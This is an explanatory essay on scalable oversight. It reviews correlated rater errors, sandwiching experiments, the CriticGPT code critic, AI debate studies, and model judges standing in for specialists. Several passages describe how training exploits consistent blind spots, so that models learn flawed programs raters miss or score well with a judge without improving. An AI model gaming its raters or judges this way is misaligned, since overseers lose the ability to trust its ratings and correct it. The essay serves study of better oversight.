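1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

or 89%.

The 89% figure assumes that a rater's mistakes are independent, but raters' mistakes usually have causes. If wrong programs come in five equally common kinds, and a rater always misses only the kind that fails on large numbers, the false acceptance rate is still 20%. But if all ten programs have the same flaw, the rater will accept all of them or none, so the chance of accepting at least one is 20% instead of 89%. Ten answers from one model to one question often share a flaw, so 89% may be far too high for a single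 batch.

For training, however, a consistent blind spot is worse than occasional carelessness, because it rewards the same flaw every time, while careless slips reward different flaws at different times and so teach the model little. As training continues, more of the wrong programs will be the kind that fails on large numbers. Once they all are, this rater will pass 100% of wrong programs while being as careful as before. A false acceptance rate measured before training can therefore be much too low for the trained model, as it was for Wen's programmers.

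### Sandwiching a model between two groups of people

Scalable oversight researchers have proposed many ways to help raters, and they need to know which ones work. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested a test called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get good answers from the model by any method except asking the experts, who check the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from GPT-3, which was trained on far more medical text than they had read, including a great deal that was wrong.

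Cotra hoped that a method that works for people at several levels of skill would keep working when the model is better than everyone. A commenter doubted this and compared the problem to that of a business owner who needs a contract. The lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually get a much better contract, even though people have had centuries to close that gap.

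Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge, and questions on the passages that Wen and colleagues later used. They had five minutes per question and could chat with an unreliable AI assistant however they liked. On the exam questions, they scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, which scored at most 66% by itself. On the passage questions, they scored 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, which scored at most 67% by itself.

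The participants did well partly because of how they questioned the assistant. They asked for facts and definitions before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early. They asked whether each option was true or false in a new conversation and watched for contradictions. For questions about passages, they asked for a quotation and looked it up.

Two features of the experiment made success easier. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a rater of real work never does. Bowman and colleagues also left out two of the ten participants because they had beaten the assistant without help. Even when the remaining participants' combined vote reached the highest level of confidence, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the passage questions.

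No experts took part either, because the datasets' official answers stood in for them. This avoids the problem that experts may be wrong. On GPQA, a 2023 set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, experts with PhDs answered 65% correctly and skilled non-experts with web access 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The page gives these figures for the 198 hardest questions, but the 65% probably describes the full set. A sandwiching study that used one such expert's answers as its reference standard would mark about a third of the questions against a wrong answer.

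GPQA also no longer works as a sandwich for the best models. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4% on the 198 questions in October 2026, well above the experts. Researchers can still make a sandwich by handicapping people who could do a task, for instance by giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts. But if no group of people is better than the model, researchers need a reference standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

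### Critics that find bugs and invent them

A more direct remedy is to have a second model point out possible mistakes to the rater. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir", so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT caught this mistake, but it also criticised the function for being unable to write to files, which the task didn't require.

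To train the critic, OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. Knowing a bug's location made them agree much more often about which critique was better. They often disagreed when they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code with no known bug.

CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it reported far more trivial problems and imaginary bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's, but more than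 those written without its help.

OpenAI also ran a critic model on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had already called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it flagged, and raters may accept a false criticism. Still, raters had evidently approved many bad answers that training would then have rewarded.

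In the experiment most like Wen's, critiques from an early critic gave raters no significant help. McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to hard programming-competition problems until they had pairs in which one worked and the other only looked as if it did. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working one and could not run the code. The team suspects that finding the solutions that only looked right took much more computing power than writing a single critique of each. This critic helped least with the errors that raters most needed help to see, though one with more computing power might do better.

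McAleese and colleagues measured how many bugs people caught, but not whether a model trained on their corrected ratings wrote better code. They warn that critics may add consistent biases of their own to the ratings. Training could then favour errors the critic overlooks, as with the programs that fail on large numbers.

### Debate and other help for raters since 2025

More recent studies of AI help for raters have had mixed results, partly because they use different baselines. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading two models argue opposite sides. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single model (consultancy) lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though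 more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong. Its data don't support its claim that the benefit carried over to related topics, because the gain there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) compared several kinds of structured help with a stronger baseline, in which people simply talked to a model that was usually right. Its two studies found no overall advantage for the structured help. Consultancy does badly in other experiments, probably because they make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser is mostly right and trying to help, people gain a lot by agreeing with it, so a more elaborate method can add little.

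A rater who gains accuracy mainly by agreeing with a model does little to catch its mistakes. For training, the important measure is how many of the model's wrong answers the rater accepts, and that number can rise even as overall accuracy improves. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A rater who accepts every answer is 90% accurate but has a false acceptance rate of 100%. A rater who rejects eight of the ten wrong answers and 15 of the right ones is only 83% accurate, but would do much more to stop training from rewarding mistakes.

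### Model judges in place of specialists

Many developers have a model judge the answers to avoid paying specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in two professions. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers to questions in their field. Each pair had one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and people with no special training judged the same pairs.

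| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with untrained people | 80% | 80% |

With two possible answers, guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so GPT-4 was roughly halfway between guessing and a fellow specialist. Telling it to act as an expert raised agreement by four percentage points, which may be only one question out of 25.

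In the written explanations, GPT-4 tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the psychologists often preferred short ones because too much information can worry an anxious client. One psychologist rejected as "harmful, bad" an answer that told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked this kind of harm and repeated details from the answers instead. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed with untrained people because developers had trained it mostly on such people's preferences. That would fit the results, but the study did not test it.

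Newer AI judges sometimes agree more with experts than with the public. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings from Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with those that experts and crowd workers had given the same summaries. Both models agreed much more with the experts than with the crowd on coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. On fluency, however, the models and the crowd both agreed with the experts less than chance would predict, and the models gave much lower scores than the experts did.

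How well a model can replace a specialist depends heavily on what it has to judge. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models scored answers to questions about culture. When the rubric asked for something the models could verify, their agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with one another. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. In law, *LexRubric* (2026) reports high agreement between a model and three legal experts who marked answers one criterion at a time.

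*BenGER* (2026) had people and models grade whole solutions to problems in German law. The highest and lowest human grades for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points. In a statistical test of whether a model could stand in for an expert grader, GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on solutions written by models. The test used only one expert, who was not grading blind. But if the result holds more widely, it is a serious problem, because developers mainly want model judges to grade models' answers, and a judge that grades people's work well may not be reliable on those.

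Agreement among several model judges can't replace a specialist's judgment either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found that models can agree with one another while agreeing much less with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

A model judge's consistency also makes it riskier as a source of rewards. Some of people's errors cancel out, but a model has the same blind spots on every answer, so training can exploit them. Developers can watch for this by having specialists periodically grade a sample of answers during training and never using those grades as a reward. If the judge's scores keep rising while the specialists' scores don't, the model being trained has probably learned to score well with the judge without giving better answers. The specialists will need enough time, and their own tests that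 differ from those used in training, or they may approve the same wrong answers.
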